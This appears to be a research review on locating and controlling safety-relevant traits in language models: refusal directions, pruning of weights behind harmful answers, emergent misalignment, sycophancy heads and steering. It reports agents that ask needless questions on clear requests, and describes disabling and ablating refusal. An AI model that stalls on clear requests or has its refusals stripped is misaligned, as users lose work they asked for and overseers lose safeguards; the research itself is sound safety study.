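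The researchers then extracted a difference-of-means vector at each position. In Llama 3, the harmfulness vector made the model refuse 94 per cent of harmless requests at the best layer, and the refusal vector made it refuse 100 per cent. In Llama 2, the two vectors had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.1. This low similarity alone is weak evidence that the vectors represent different things, because a model may represent the same property differently at different tokens.

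Zhao and colleagues ran a better test, in which the two directions should push the answer in opposite ways. They asked the model whether a request could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction usually left it at "No". A general push towards agreement can't explain the first result, since the harmfulness direction makes models refuse more in ordinary conversation. The second result is less conclusive, because a refusal direction would favour words like "No", and that push could hide a change in how the model judged the request.

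The harmfulness directions also varied more between categories of risk than the refusal directions did. This would make sense if the model detected several kinds of harm and then responded to them in a similar way.

### From recognition to refusal

Frank looked for the components that link recognition to refusal, using political censorship and harmful requests as test cases. The most detailed analysis compared 120 sensitive prompts with matched controls in Qwen3-8B, which has 1,152 attention heads. Frank first used direct attribution, which measures how much each head's own output favours refusal words over the start of a normal answer. As a second screen, Frank weakened the "sensitive" direction in each candidate head, then used activation patching to test the ten heads with the largest effects.

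The patching experiments measured the model's loss on the answer it would have given to the control prompt. The loss is higher when the model assigns that answer a lower probability. Suppose the loss is 3 after the sensitive prompt and 1 after the control, a gap of 2. If copying one head's activation from the control run into the sensitive run lowers the loss from 3 to 2.9, the head's necessity is 0.1/2, or 5 per cent. If copying its activation from the sensitive run into the control run raises the loss from 1 to 1.04, its sufficiency is 0.04/2, or 2 per cent.

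Frank calls a head with both effects a gate if later heads also depend on it. The later heads that strengthen the signal towards refusal are amplifiers. Finally, Frank disabled the gate and checked whether the later heads contributed less.

| Model | Layer of the gate head | Necessity | Sufficiency | Later heads that contributed less without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 17 | 1.13% | 0.34% | 5 of 6 |
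| Phi-4-mini | 13 | 3.37% | 3.31% | 3 of 5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 13 | 8.45% | 1.34% | 2 of 3 |

The gate in Qwen acts mainly through other heads, so it ranked only 292nd in direct attribution. Researchers who kept only the heads with the largest direct contributions to the output would have missed it.

The effects are real but small. In Qwen, none of 10,000 random reshufflings of the signs matched the gate's combined score, but the gate accounted for only about 1 per cent of the gap. Human raters also read 33 of Phi's answers to safety prompts under each condition, to test whether such heads affect what the model writes. The model refused in all 33 answers when unaltered, in 32 when Frank intervened on the gate alone, and in eight when the intervention covered ten heads spread over several layers. Refusal therefore depends on many heads, though a single one may help to start the process.

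The search also left much of the model unexplored. Patching covered only ten of Qwen's heads, and the MLP blocks, which supplied about 23 per cent of the direct attribution, were not analysed in detail. Similar screens found candidate heads in nine other models, with up to 72 billion parameters, but did not test whether later heads depend on them. In all four pairs of smaller and larger models, the strongest single head mattered less in the larger one.

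### The weights that carry refusal over

Attention heads seem much less important when researchers transplant weights. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) copied selected weights from a safety-trained model into a base model with the same architecture, then read every answer to see whether it was a refusal. They did this with two pairs of models, one built on a 28-layer Qwen model and the other on Llama-3.1-8B.

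For their largest test, they used the Qwen pair and chose 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, all of which the safety-trained model refused and the base model answered. The original models would therefore score 100 and 0 in both columns of the table.

| Weights copied into the base model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, all layers | 8 | 2 |
| MLP, all layers | 61 | 33 |
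| Attention and MLP, first half of the layers | 24 | 4 |
| Attention and MLP, second half of the layers | 44 | 7 |
| MLP, layers 8 to 11 only | 13 | 1 |

MLP weights also did better than attention weights on all three smaller sets of harmful requests in both pairs. Size explains some of this advantage, since MLP blocks in these models hold several times as many weights as attention blocks. The MLP weights also brought over many mistaken refusals, so in the Qwen pair the MLP blocks don't cleanly separate useful from excessive caution.

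The evidence for a particular depth is weaker. Zong and colleagues divided the MLP layers into groups of four and repeatedly added the group that gained the most refusals. They ran six searches, one for each combination of model pair and test set, and chose layers 8 to 11 first in all of them. But this group led the runner-up by only one request in four of the searches and tied on refusals in the other two, where the researchers broke the tie by counting other safe answers. In the test with 100 harmful requests, it led by 13 refusals to 11. The agreement across six searches is still striking, although searches with the same models aren't independent. A comparison of the Qwen model's halves is also evidence against this depth, because the second half carried over more refusals than the first, which contains layers 8 to 11.

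The effects of the layer groups also don't simply add together. On one set of 30 harmful requests, copying six of the seven MLP groups produced 24 refusals, and adding the last group reduced this to 19. Training fits weights to the rest of their own network, so a transplanted group may work badly in a mixture of two models. A group's contribution therefore depends on which others are present, and a map with one fixed score per layer would be misleading.

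These findings are compatible with Frank's. Transplantation compares a model before and after safety training, so it finds the weights that this training changed in ways that matter. An attention head that already moved the relevant information before the training could remain essential to refusal, even if transplanting it didn't make another model refuse. Patching would find such a head, but transplantation would miss it. The two groups also studied different models and tested different sets of components, so they haven't yet tested this explanation directly.

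### Pruning the weights behind harmful answers

Recognizing a harmful request and refusing it both happen before a model writes an answer. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for the individual weights a model needs to write a harmful answer when it does comply. Their main models were Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, all trained as assistants.

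They started from 412 harmful requests with harmful answers. For each answer they computed the loss L, which is the negative logarithm of the answer's probability, and gave every weight W the importance score

I(W) = W · ∂L/∂W,

averaged over the answers. Setting W to zero changes the loss by about −I(W). If a weight is 0.5 and the gradient is −0.2, its score is −0.1, and removing it raises the loss by about 0.1. The harmful answer becomes less probable, so the weight was helping to produce it. A positive score means that the weight works against the answer, and the researchers left such weights alone. Without the sign, they couldn't have told the two kinds apart.

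Many of the weights that help with harmful answers also help with ordinary language. To protect these, Orgad and colleagues scored every weight again on 412 ordinary instructions and their answers. Here they ignored the sign and protected any weight with a large effect in either direction. If H(q) is the top fraction q of weights for harmful answers and B(p) the top fraction p for ordinary ones, they pruned

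H(q) − B(p),

the weights in the first set that are not in the second. They chose p and q on separate validation requests, aiming for low harmfulness without losing much accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions.

The final sets contained about 0.0005 to 0.001 per cent of each model's parameters, or 40,000 to 80,000 weights in a model with 8 billion. A classifier scored each answer from 0 (harmless or refused) to 1 (fully harmful and specific). Scores fell under all eight conditions that the group used to get past the models' refusals, though under one of them Llama's score stayed above half its original value.

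Pruning could have achieved this just by making the models refuse more, so the researchers also tested models whose refusals they had disabled. Pruning could reduce these models' harmfulness on the validation requests by 82 per cent in Llama and by 95 and 91 per cent in the two Qwen models, while lowering TriviaQA scores by at most five points. The answers were often incoherent rather than safe. Pruning had less effect on requests from a different source, again with refusals disabled. Llama's harmfulness score fell from 0.67 to 0.35, and the larger Qwen model still scored 0.46 after pruning.

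Three controls suggest that the particular weights matter. Pruning random weights of similar size in the same parts of the model changed almost nothing, and pruning the next-ranked weights had less effect on harmfulness. When the group tried to prune factual knowledge instead, the model also lost some of its ability to write harmful answers, so the method doesn't separate every ability it targets from the rest of the model.

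### Transfer between types of harm

Different types of harmful output appear to depend on many of the same weights. Orgad and colleagues selected weights using one type of harm, pruned them, and tested the model on another type, after removing examples that belonged to both. Pruning weights chosen from malware answers also reduced hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm, and nearly all other combinations showed the same transfer. The weight sets for different harms also overlapped substantially, while their overlap with weights for trivia questions was close to zero.

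This contrasts with the earlier finding that harmfulness directions differ between types of risk. A model could distinguish many kinds of harm when it reads a request but rely on shared weights when it writes an answer. Those weights might support whatever the harmful answers in the data share and ordinary answers lack, such as a tendency to continue on topics the model was trained to avoid, without encoding harm as a concept.

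The side effects fit this explanation. General benchmark scores stayed largely intact, but instruction following declined most, and the pruned models refused more often. Llama's refusal rate on harmless questions about financial advice rose from 2.3 to 70.1 per cent. The smaller Qwen model still answered most of the questions, but it apologised first in 73 per cent of cases, which it had never done before pruning. Financial advice is close to subjects that models learn to refuse, such as insider trading, and the standard benchmarks include few such borderline questions.

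Pruning did less damage to the models' understanding of harm than to their ability to write harmful answers. Llama's score for explaining why a request was harmful fell from 4.6 to 4.2 out of 5, while its score for harmful answers fell from 0.55 to 0.04 out of 1. It still recognised harmful requests, but it also labelled 32 per cent of harmless ones as harmful, up from 2 per cent. When the researchers separately pruned the weights behind refusal, the models could still write harmful answers. Each ability can therefore fail without the other, which supports the view that they depend on different weights. Further training on harmful examples largely restored harmful answers in the pruned models, so the knowledge behind them had mostly survived.

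### How alignment training changes the picture

Orgad and colleagues think alignment training makes these weights separable. With a loss of at most five points on TriviaQA, they could reduce harmful answers by 47.5 per cent in the version of Llama-3.1-8B that had only been pretrained, and by 92.2 per cent in the version trained as an assistant.

Researchers can study OLMo-3-7B more closely because its developers published versions from successive stages of training. The table shows the largest reduction in harmfulness within the same five-point limit, both with the model's refusals enabled and with them disabled.

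| Latest stage of training | Refusals in place | Refusals disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 37% | not tested |
| Mid-training | 46% | not tested |
| Training on long texts | 70% | not tested |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82% | 39% |
| Preference training | 98% | 83% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99% | 73% |

After supervised fine-tuning, pruning reduces harmfulness mostly by making the model refuse more often. It raised the refusal rate from 46 to 96 per cent, and harmfulness fell far less once the researchers disabled refusals. They could also directly impair the writing of harmful answers only after preference training. Mistral-7B-Instruct, which learned to follow instructions without explicit safety training, resembles the model after supervised fine-tuning. Pruning reduced its harmfulness by 66 per cent, but by only 12 per cent when the researchers disabled refusals.

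Each OLMo version has had more training of every kind than the one before, so the sequence can't show that preference training caused the change. The percentages are also measured from different baseline levels of harmfulness. With refusals in place, for example, the unpruned model scored 0.59 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.28 after preference training. A controlled experiment would train copies of one model for the same length of time, with and without preferences about safety. Model size also seems to matter, since the abilities were inseparable in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and most separable in the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models.

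### A narrow band for refusal but not for harmful answers

A small set of weights can be spread over the whole model. To measure the spread, Orgad and colleagues took the weights they had found for each behaviour and pruned only those within a run of consecutive transformer blocks. A run counted as successful if pruning its weights gave a harmfulness score within 0.05 of the score from pruning the whole set. They decided beforehand to call a behaviour localised only if a run of at most a quarter of the blocks succeeded.

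Five to seven consecutive blocks, or 11 to 16 per cent of the model, reproduced the full refusal effect in all three models. These bands lay in the middle to upper part of each network, deeper than the layers Zong's group identified. In the Llama architecture, which both groups used, the two ranges share only one layer. The results are compatible because the models had different safety training, and the layers that can add refusal to one model need not be those whose loss removes it from another.

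The search found no short run of blocks that worked for harmful answers. In Llama, the smallest run that worked covered 16 of the 32 blocks. Pruning weights only in the best run of eight blocks within it left a score of 0.61, close to the unpruned model's 0.67. In the two Qwen models, even half of the blocks were not enough. Removing these weights evidently has little effect unless it is done across much of the network.

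The comparison isn't quite fair, however, because the researchers found the refusal weights for this test with an older method that prunes about 2,600 times as many weights as their own. If those weights were evenly spread, a band with 11 to 16 per cent of them would hold roughly 300 to 400 times as many as the whole set for harmful answers. Refusal may look more compact partly because each block loses so many more weights. Repeating the search with sets of equal size would show how much of the contrast remains.

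The experiments show that harmful answers depend on the selected weights, but even the complete set can't produce them alone. When the researchers kept only those weights and set the rest to zero, the model collapsed. Producing a harmful answer also takes grammar, factual knowledge and most of what the model uses for any other text.

### Weights behind emergent misalignment

Orgad and colleagues also applied their method to emergent misalignment, in which narrow fine-tuning leads to broadly harmful behaviour. They used three sets of 6,000 examples each, containing bad medical advice, dangerous advice on extreme sports and risky financial advice. For each set, the procedure was as follows:

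1. Fine-tune the model on 5,000 of the examples.
2. Have this model answer the other 1,000 prompts, and score the weights on its answers.
3. Prune the selected weights from the original model, before any of the fine-tuning.
4. Fine-tune the pruned model on the same 5,000 examples and compare it with the model from step 1.

Both models then answered eight open-ended questions, such as what to do when bored. A judge model scored each answer out of 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as emergent misalignment only if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence and fell outside the subject of the fine-tuning, so bad financial advice from a model trained on bad financial advice didn't count.

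Pruning reduced emergent misalignment in every combination of model and training set. In most cases, pruning weights selected with one training set also reduced the misalignment caused by another. Pruning random weights did not reduce misalignment. The pruned models learned the narrow behaviour as well as the other models did. For example, they still gave bad medical advice after training on it. Pruning therefore did not reduce misalignment just by preventing the models from learning.

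Pruning the weights for harmful answers helped only occasionally and much less, so complying with a harmful request and becoming broadly misaligned seem to depend on mostly different weights. In the smaller Qwen model, however, pruning based on the extreme sports set significantly reduced coding ability. The result also concerns which weights help misalignment spread during training, and doesn't show where the trait resides once a model has it.

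### Sycophancy in attention heads

There is less evidence about other traits, but two studies connect sycophancy with particular attention heads. *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers* (2024) used path patching, a version of activation patching that traces a component's effect along particular paths through the model. It identified the 64 heads with the largest effect on the output when a user challenges a correct answer with a remark such as "I don't think that's right". It then compared where these heads and the others attend, and tested the selected heads by mean ablation, which replaces a component's activation with its average.

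*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) used probes to find the attention heads that carry information about sycophancy. In Gemma-3, probes detected sycophancy with up to 99.6 per cent accuracy in the residual stream, at layer 15, and up to 97.3 per cent in the MLP outputs, around layer 10. Probing each attention head separately showed that only a few carried the information, mostly in the middle layers, and that even fewer did in Llama-3.2.

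The 99.6 per cent figure is weak evidence of location, because the residual stream contains everything that earlier components have written to it. The MLP figure is nearly as high, so these probes don't show that sycophancy belongs to the heads rather than the MLP blocks. The comparison is also uneven, because one head produces a much smaller vector than an MLP block, and that alone may make most heads look uninformative. Path patching is better evidence that certain heads influence sycophantic answers. But transplantation experiments found little refusal in attention weights, even though patching had identified heads that contribute to it, and none of these studies transplanted the weights behind sycophancy.

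## Does finding a trait's location help to control it?

In some models, researchers have controlled a trait by changing the heads, weights or layers they traced it to. But a trait's location is a poor guide to where an intervention will work best. The success of an edit is even weaker evidence of where the model normally produces the behaviour, because edits at randomly chosen spots can work just as well.

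### Editing facts where the model stores them

The best-known test of the step from location to control concerns facts rather than traits. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, could complete correctly. They located each fact with causal tracing, a form of activation patching:

1. Give the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and record the probability of "Seattle", here 0.923.
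2. Add random noise to the input vectors for "Space Needle", which cuts the probability to 0.001.
3. Run the noised prompt again, but copy in the MLP activations of a few neighbouring layers (usually five) from the first run.
4. Measure how much of the lost probability returns.

The tracing effect is

(p_restored − p_noised) / (p_original − p_noised).

If the copied activations brought the probability of "Seattle" back to 0.462, the effect would be 0.5, and researchers would say that those layers carry much of the information about the fact.

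Hase and colleagues then replaced each fact with a false one, such as that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden. They used ROME, a method that slightly changes the weights of one MLP block, and repeated the edits at nine layers. They scored each edit by how much the false answer's probability rose, as a fraction of the largest possible rise.

Edits generally did not score higher where the tracing effect was larger, which is evidence against the idea that a fact is easiest to change where the model stores it. At layer 6, where ROME normally makes its edits, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 per cent.

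ROME almost always succeeds, with an average score above 96 per cent at every layer except the last. This makes the test a harsh one, because tracing had little variation left to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all these conditions, the layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variation on average. That left much more for tracing to explain, yet it added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing was most informative when the edit had to work on a noised prompt like those used in causal tracing, a task with little practical value.

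A likely explanation is that every layer adds to the same residual stream, so a strong enough change at one layer can override what the others add. Causal tracing finds where information about a fact passes through the model, but editing requires knowing where a change will have the most effect. The experiments covered only short factual statements and two fairly small models, so the result may not hold for traits.

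*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) disputes the conclusion for facts too, on the grounds that some localisation methods are better than others. Methods that look for the components with the largest effect on the output tend to find those that format a fact to suit the prompt. Edits to these components can fail when someone asks for the fact in another format, and further training can restore the old answer. Edits to the components that retrieve the fact proved more robust. A good location may therefore make an edit last longer, even if it hardly affects whether the edit works at first, and an edit that removes a dangerous trait needs to last.

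### Where a probe reads best

Researchers often use a probe to decide where to steer, on the assumption that a trait is easiest to change where it is easiest to read. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this for directions within a layer. They built a family of directions

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ,

where Δμ is the difference between the average activations of two classes, such as true and false answers, and Σ describes how much the activations vary within each class. A small λ gives a direction suited to probing, and a very large λ gives the plain difference of means.

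Suppose the two averages differ by (1, 1), and activations within each class have a variance of 4 along the first axis and 1 along the second. With λ = 0, the formula gives a probe direction of (0.25, 1). The probe relies mostly on the second axis because the first is noisier. But moving from the average false answer to the average true one requires a shift of (1, 1), which is about 31 degrees away from the probe's direction.

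Sadeghi and Becker compared all directions at the same level of side effect, measured as the change in next-word predictions on neutral sentences. For truthfulness and sentiment in three models, the best steering direction was always closer to the difference of means than the best probe was. When they repeated the comparison at ten depths, the pattern held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

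The best layer for detecting a trait can also differ from the best layer for steering it. In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) steered the emotional tone of three models that process text, sound and images. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, their probes worked best at the last layer, but adding a "joy" vector there raised a classifier's joy score by only 0.02, the same as a random vector. Steering four earlier layers together raised it by 0.55. Most of the 26-fold gap the paper reports comes from comparing four layers with one. Steering the best single layer in the same table raised the score by 0.15, about seven times the effect at the last layer, though its confidence interval just included zero.

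Probe accuracy is sometimes useful for choosing which layer to steer. In the speech models of *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026), the correlation between a layer's probe accuracy and the benefit of steering there was almost zero in one set-up and 0.64 in another. Steering a single layer may also fail whichever layer is chosen. *Stories in Space* (2026) reports that a shift along a probe's direction at one layer faded within a few layers, while the effect of steering a range of layers lasted through to the output.

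### Random heads that work as well

To infer a behaviour's location from control over it, researchers usually find some attention heads with a probe, edit them, see the behaviour change and conclude that the heads encode it. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, built a case in which this evidence looks strong but is misleading.

The experiment followed Li and colleagues' inference-time intervention, which chooses attention heads by probe accuracy and adds a truthfulness vector to each. It tested Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 heads, on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The main score multiplied truthfulness by informativeness, so a model couldn't do well by declining to answer.

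Wang and Veitch found that adding the usual vectors to the 16 heads with the best probes worked much better than adding them to 16 random heads. They drew 16 random sets, and the difference was far too large to be due to chance. But the comparison favours the chosen heads. If a head's activations barely separate true from false answers, the vector computed from them will be mostly noise, and the head will look unimportant because the edit was poor.

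A fairer comparison would give each set of heads the best edit possible. Wang and Veitch searched for it with preference training, which adjusted the edit until the model favoured truthful answers over false ones. The edit changes the residual stream r after a layer to

r′ = r + (a·o) Σ Wₕbₕ,

where o contains the outputs of all the layer's heads, Wₕ is the existing matrix through which head h writes to the stream, and the sum runs over the chosen heads. Training learns the vectors bₕ, which set what each head adds, and a, which sets how strongly.

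With these edits, the 16 chosen heads made the model about as truthful and informative as preference training across all its heads. Random sets of 16 heads often did just as well. Wang and Veitch then tried 24 random heads one at a time, and five of them each matched the full training on their own. None of the five had high probe accuracy. If the same proportion held throughout the model, more than 200 heads would each be enough on their own.

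The edit writes through a single head, but its strength, a·o, depends on every head in the layer, so the edit can use information from outside that head. Edits through the other 19 heads worked less well, so location made some difference. The experiment covers only one trait in one small model, but it shows that a trained edit can write to the residual stream through a head regardless of what that head did before.

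If "localised" means only that an edit at a certain place can change the behaviour, any successful edit proves by definition that the trait is localised. Developers who want to monitor truthfulness by watching a few heads need a much stronger kind of localisation, because the monitor would fail if changes elsewhere could make the model untruthful. Wang and Veitch argue that the location would then have to be unique, or at least necessary. The probe-selected heads did keep a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, so they may have some connection with which answers the model rates as likely, if not with what it writes.

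### Many directions with the same effect

Even at a single layer, a successful steering vector need not be the direction that the model itself uses. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, call a steering vector identifiable if no vector in another direction would produce the same outputs for all prompts and strengths. They argue that steering vectors are not identifiable, given three assumptions:

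- The model's computations are smooth enough that a small change in the activations has a roughly linear effect on the output.
- The prompts vary enough for different levels of the trait to produce different activations.
- Steering at the chosen layer can affect the output at all.

Under the linear approximation, steering changes the output logits o to

o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv,

where the matrix J (the Jacobian) gives the effect of each activation coordinate on each logit. If some vector v₀ satisfies Jv₀ = 0, then v and v + v₀ have the same effect. For example, suppose that the later layers respond only to the first of two coordinates, so that J = (2, 0). The vectors (1, 0) and (1, 5) both change the logit by 2α, although they point 79 degrees apart. Any multiple of (0, 1) would do in place of (0, 5), so infinitely many vectors are equivalent.

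The argument depends on there being directions with no effect on the output, but real models may not have any. J has far more rows (one for each token in the vocabulary) than columns, so it may not map any direction exactly to zero. J also changes with the prompt, so v₀ would have to have no effect on the output for any prompt. As evidence that such directions exist, Venkatesh and Kurapath measured the activations of Llama-3.1-8B on 200 prompts and found that they varied along only about 60 of 4,096 dimensions. But activations from 200 prompts can vary along at most 199 dimensions, so this method would find a large inactive region in any model of that width. They acknowledge that they haven't shown that this region matches the directions with no effect on the output.

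The results of their behavioural tests are also mixed. They steered two models towards five traits, such as politeness, with and without a random perpendicular vector added to the steering vector. Classifiers scored the two sets of answers almost the same, with an average Cohen's d of 0.12 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen2.5-3B. However, in a separate test, adding a perpendicular vector as long as the steering vector changed Qwen's logits by 85 to 105 per cent as much as the steering vector itself had, so the outputs were far from identical.

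In the logit test, replacing the steering vector with a random one changed the logits more than adding the perpendicular vector did. In Qwen, the change from adding was 0.67 to 0.73 times the change from replacing. Geometry alone would give a ratio of about 0.71, because two perpendicular vectors of length 1 are √2 apart, while adding one to the other produces a shift of only 1. Only Llama's ratios, which went as low as 0.47, suggest an effect beyond this geometry.

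A good trait score alone doesn't show that a steering vector is the model's own representation of the trait. The score is a single number, so its response to a small steering change depends only on the vector's projection onto one direction, the score's gradient. Vectors with the same projection therefore raise the score equally, however much they otherwise differ.

In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) studied how many directions it takes to control refusal fully, both inducing it by adding the directions and suppressing it by ablating them. They compared activations for harmful and harmless requests in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, and used three methods to extract one, two, three or five directions. For refusals of harmful requests, one direction was enough, and using more helped little.

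In Qwen, all three methods produced a working direction. In Llama, the average difference (from K-means clustering) and the main axis of the raw differences (from singular value decomposition) worked, but the main axis of variation around the average (from principal component analysis) did not. The two successful directions in Llama may be nearly the same, because the main axis of a set of similar differences lies close to their average. The Qwen results are therefore better evidence that distinct directions can have the same effect. This agrees with Wollschläger and colleagues' earlier finding of a cone of refusal directions.

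The results were very different when the models were instructed to refuse every request. Ablating even five directions extracted for this general refusal had little effect in Llama and made many of Qwen's answers incoherent. Ablating the directions for refusing harmful requests didn't suppress general refusal either. Refusals that read alike can evidently depend on different internal states. But part of the contrast may come from how the directions were extracted, because those for general refusal came from differences between answers rather than between requests.

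### Agents that ask needless questions

In *Human Interventions as Labels*, Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026) studied the full process of locating a trait and then controlling it in small AI agents. In each episode, the agent receives a request and a workspace containing three items. For example, the user asks it to ship the draft addressed to Sam. Only one item is a draft for Sam, yet the agent asks which draft the user means. Each clear request is paired with an identically worded request in a different workspace, where the wording is ambiguous and the agent should ask a question.

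A fixed rule marked the needless questions in place of a human supervisor. Two human annotators checked a sample and agreed closely with the rule. The method needs models that sometimes ask needlessly and sometimes act, and only five of thirteen candidate families did both. Four of the five asked needless questions in response to about 84 to 90 per cent of clear requests, and the fifth, Phi-4, did so for about 36 per cent.

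The researchers trained a probe at the last token of the prompt to predict whether the agent would ask or act. They then changed the activation h only along the probe's direction d, a unit vector:

h′ = h + (t − h·d)d.

The intervention sets the reading along d to a target t. Suppose the reading averages 6 when the agent asks and 2 when it acts. The milder dose sets it to 2, and the stronger dose sets it to −2, twice as far from the asking average. The researchers chose the layer on training episodes, then tested it once on new ones.

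| Model | Layer and relative depth | Needless questions reversed, milder dose | Needless questions reversed, stronger dose | Reversed by a random direction, milder dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28 (78%) | 20% | 97% | 0 of 74 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 21 (81%) | 12% | 83% | 0 of 76 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 21 (66%) | 20% | 72% | 0 of 79 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 22 (55%) | 16% | 95% | 0 of 81 |
| Phi-4 | 22 (55%) | 75% | 100% | 0 of 24 |

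When steering replaced a question with an action, the action was usually right. In Qwen, the action was on the correct item in 95 per cent of the steered answers. The depth varied so much between models that coordinates found in one would have been useless in most of the others.

The rates of 72 to 100 per cent come from the stronger dose, which pushes activations beyond their usual range for acting. At the milder dose, which is closer to what happens in an ordinary episode, steering along the chosen direction reversed no more than a fifth of the needless questions in four families. The random controls are also weaker than they look. The researchers ran them only at the milder dose, and they barely moved the activation because asking and acting hardly differ along a random direction. A random push of the same length would have been a better control.

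A second probe read what Zavattari and colleagues call the model's belief about whether the request was ambiguous. In four families, this reading was about the same when the agents asked needless questions as when they acted. The directions for belief and decision were nearly perpendicular. In the two families tested, setting the belief to "clearly unambiguous" removed at most one needless question in more than 70. The decision therefore doesn't seem to depend on the belief, so better detection of ambiguity probably wouldn't help these models. But it might help Phi-4, whose readings were much closer to "ambiguous" when it asked needless questions.

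The separation between belief and decision proved useful at run time. In Qwen, the researchers steered only when one probe indicated "unambiguous" and the other predicted a question. Over three runs of 200 episodes, this cut total failures by 74 to 83 per cent and suppressed only two to four of about 93 legitimate questions. Telling the agent in its prompt not to ask unnecessary questions made the supervisor step in more often. Localisation clearly helped here, although much of the benefit came from knowing when to steer. In Gemma, a general direction for asking or not asking, taken from opposite instructions, reduced the supervisor's workload more than the probe's direction did.

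Some failures had no location in the weights. In an earlier version of the task, three models repeated a question in 45 to 67 per cent of episodes, even though the user had already answered it. When the researchers retested two of these models with a prompt that showed the agent its own earlier question, the repetition stopped completely.

### Training only the located layers

Zavattari and colleagues also tried to build the correction into the weights. They fine-tuned each model on the same corrections in two ways, using LoRA either in a band of layers around the located decision or in all layers. A run passed if it met four conditions set in advance:

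- It at least halved the supervisor's interventions.
- It reduced the supervisor's total workload, including the time spent watching, by at least half.
- It lost no more than ten of about 100 legitimate questions.
- It lowered a test of general ability by no more than five points.

| Model | Cosine between decision and style | Depth of peak effect | Runs passed, located band | Runs passed, all layers |
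|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.12 | 78% | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.52 | 81% | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.07 | 53% | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.42 | 55% | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4 | 0.21 to 0.52 | 55 to 85% | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Training the located band was reliably better only in Qwen, where training all layers made the agent drop too many legitimate questions. In Gemma, training the band made the agent stop asking altogether, even when the request was ambiguous. Nemo's agent dropped 51 to 92 legitimate questions, and OLMo's dropped 12 to 15. Phi-4 passed one run out of three, partly because it asked few needless questions to begin with, so a handful of episodes could change the percentages a lot.

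Even Qwen's result doesn't show that the location itself helped. The band contained 3.3 million trainable parameters, compared with 15 million for all layers, and a smaller change may have done less damage wherever it was made. Training an equally narrow band elsewhere in the model would separate the two explanations.

In Gemma, the result depended on how many layers the band included. With three layers, the training couldn't fit the corrections. With eight to 12, the agent fitted them by learning never to ask. It learned to act on clear requests and still ask about ambiguous ones only when the band included 18 of the 26 layers. A band around the decision may therefore be wide enough to suppress a behaviour but too narrow to make it depend on the circumstances, as most alignment problems require.

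Zavattari and colleagues tried to predict which models would benefit from local training. Their first rule used the cosine between the decision direction and the "style" direction, which is taken from opposite instructions. Qwen had a low cosine and Gemma a high one, so they expected local training to work where the cosine was low. But OLMo had the lowest cosine, and its result was the opposite of what the rule predicted.

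The researchers then noticed that the effect peaked near the middle of OLMo and much later in Qwen and Gemma. These peaks come from an exploratory search, which is why OLMo's depth differs between the two tables. A revised rule predicted that local training would fail when the peak was near the middle. Both rules correctly predicted failure in Nemo, but they disagreed about Phi-4. The original rule predicted that local training would pass every condition, while the revised rule predicted that it would lose too many legitimate questions. In the first run, local training kept enough legitimate questions but reduced the workload by only 28 per cent, so both rules were wrong. The researchers had agreed on a stopping rule beforehand and didn't fit a third prediction rule to the same five models.

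### Evidence for a localisation claim

*High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems in statistics, notes that researchers have no agreed way to tell whether an interpretation is complete, minimal or generalisable. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, argue that as tools for observing models improve, the harder problem is working out which mechanism the observations support. A convincing claim would need at least five kinds of evidence: necessity, sufficiency, specificity, matched random controls and prediction in advance.

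A component can be sufficient for a trait without being necessary, or necessary without being sufficient. Suppose a model refuses whenever head A or head B is active. Removing A changes nothing because B is still active, so A looks unimportant although the model uses it. If refusal requires both heads, removing either one stops it, but activating one alone does nothing. Researchers who only remove heads or only activate them, one at a time, would misread one of these circuits, so they need to remove and activate components in combination.

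More than one location may control a trait. In the refusal experiments, ablating a single direction was enough to suppress refusals of harmful requests, but Qwen had other directions that also worked. Showing that a trait resides in only one place therefore requires a search for alternatives.

An intervention is specific if it changes the intended behaviour and little else. At the milder dose, the style direction reversed all 76 of Gemma's needless questions, while the probe's direction reversed nine, so controlling the decision in this case may mean little more than changing the form of the agent's reply. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) similarly warns that a probe trained to separate a model's right and wrong answers may detect the answer the model has already settled on, rather than the reasoning that led to it.

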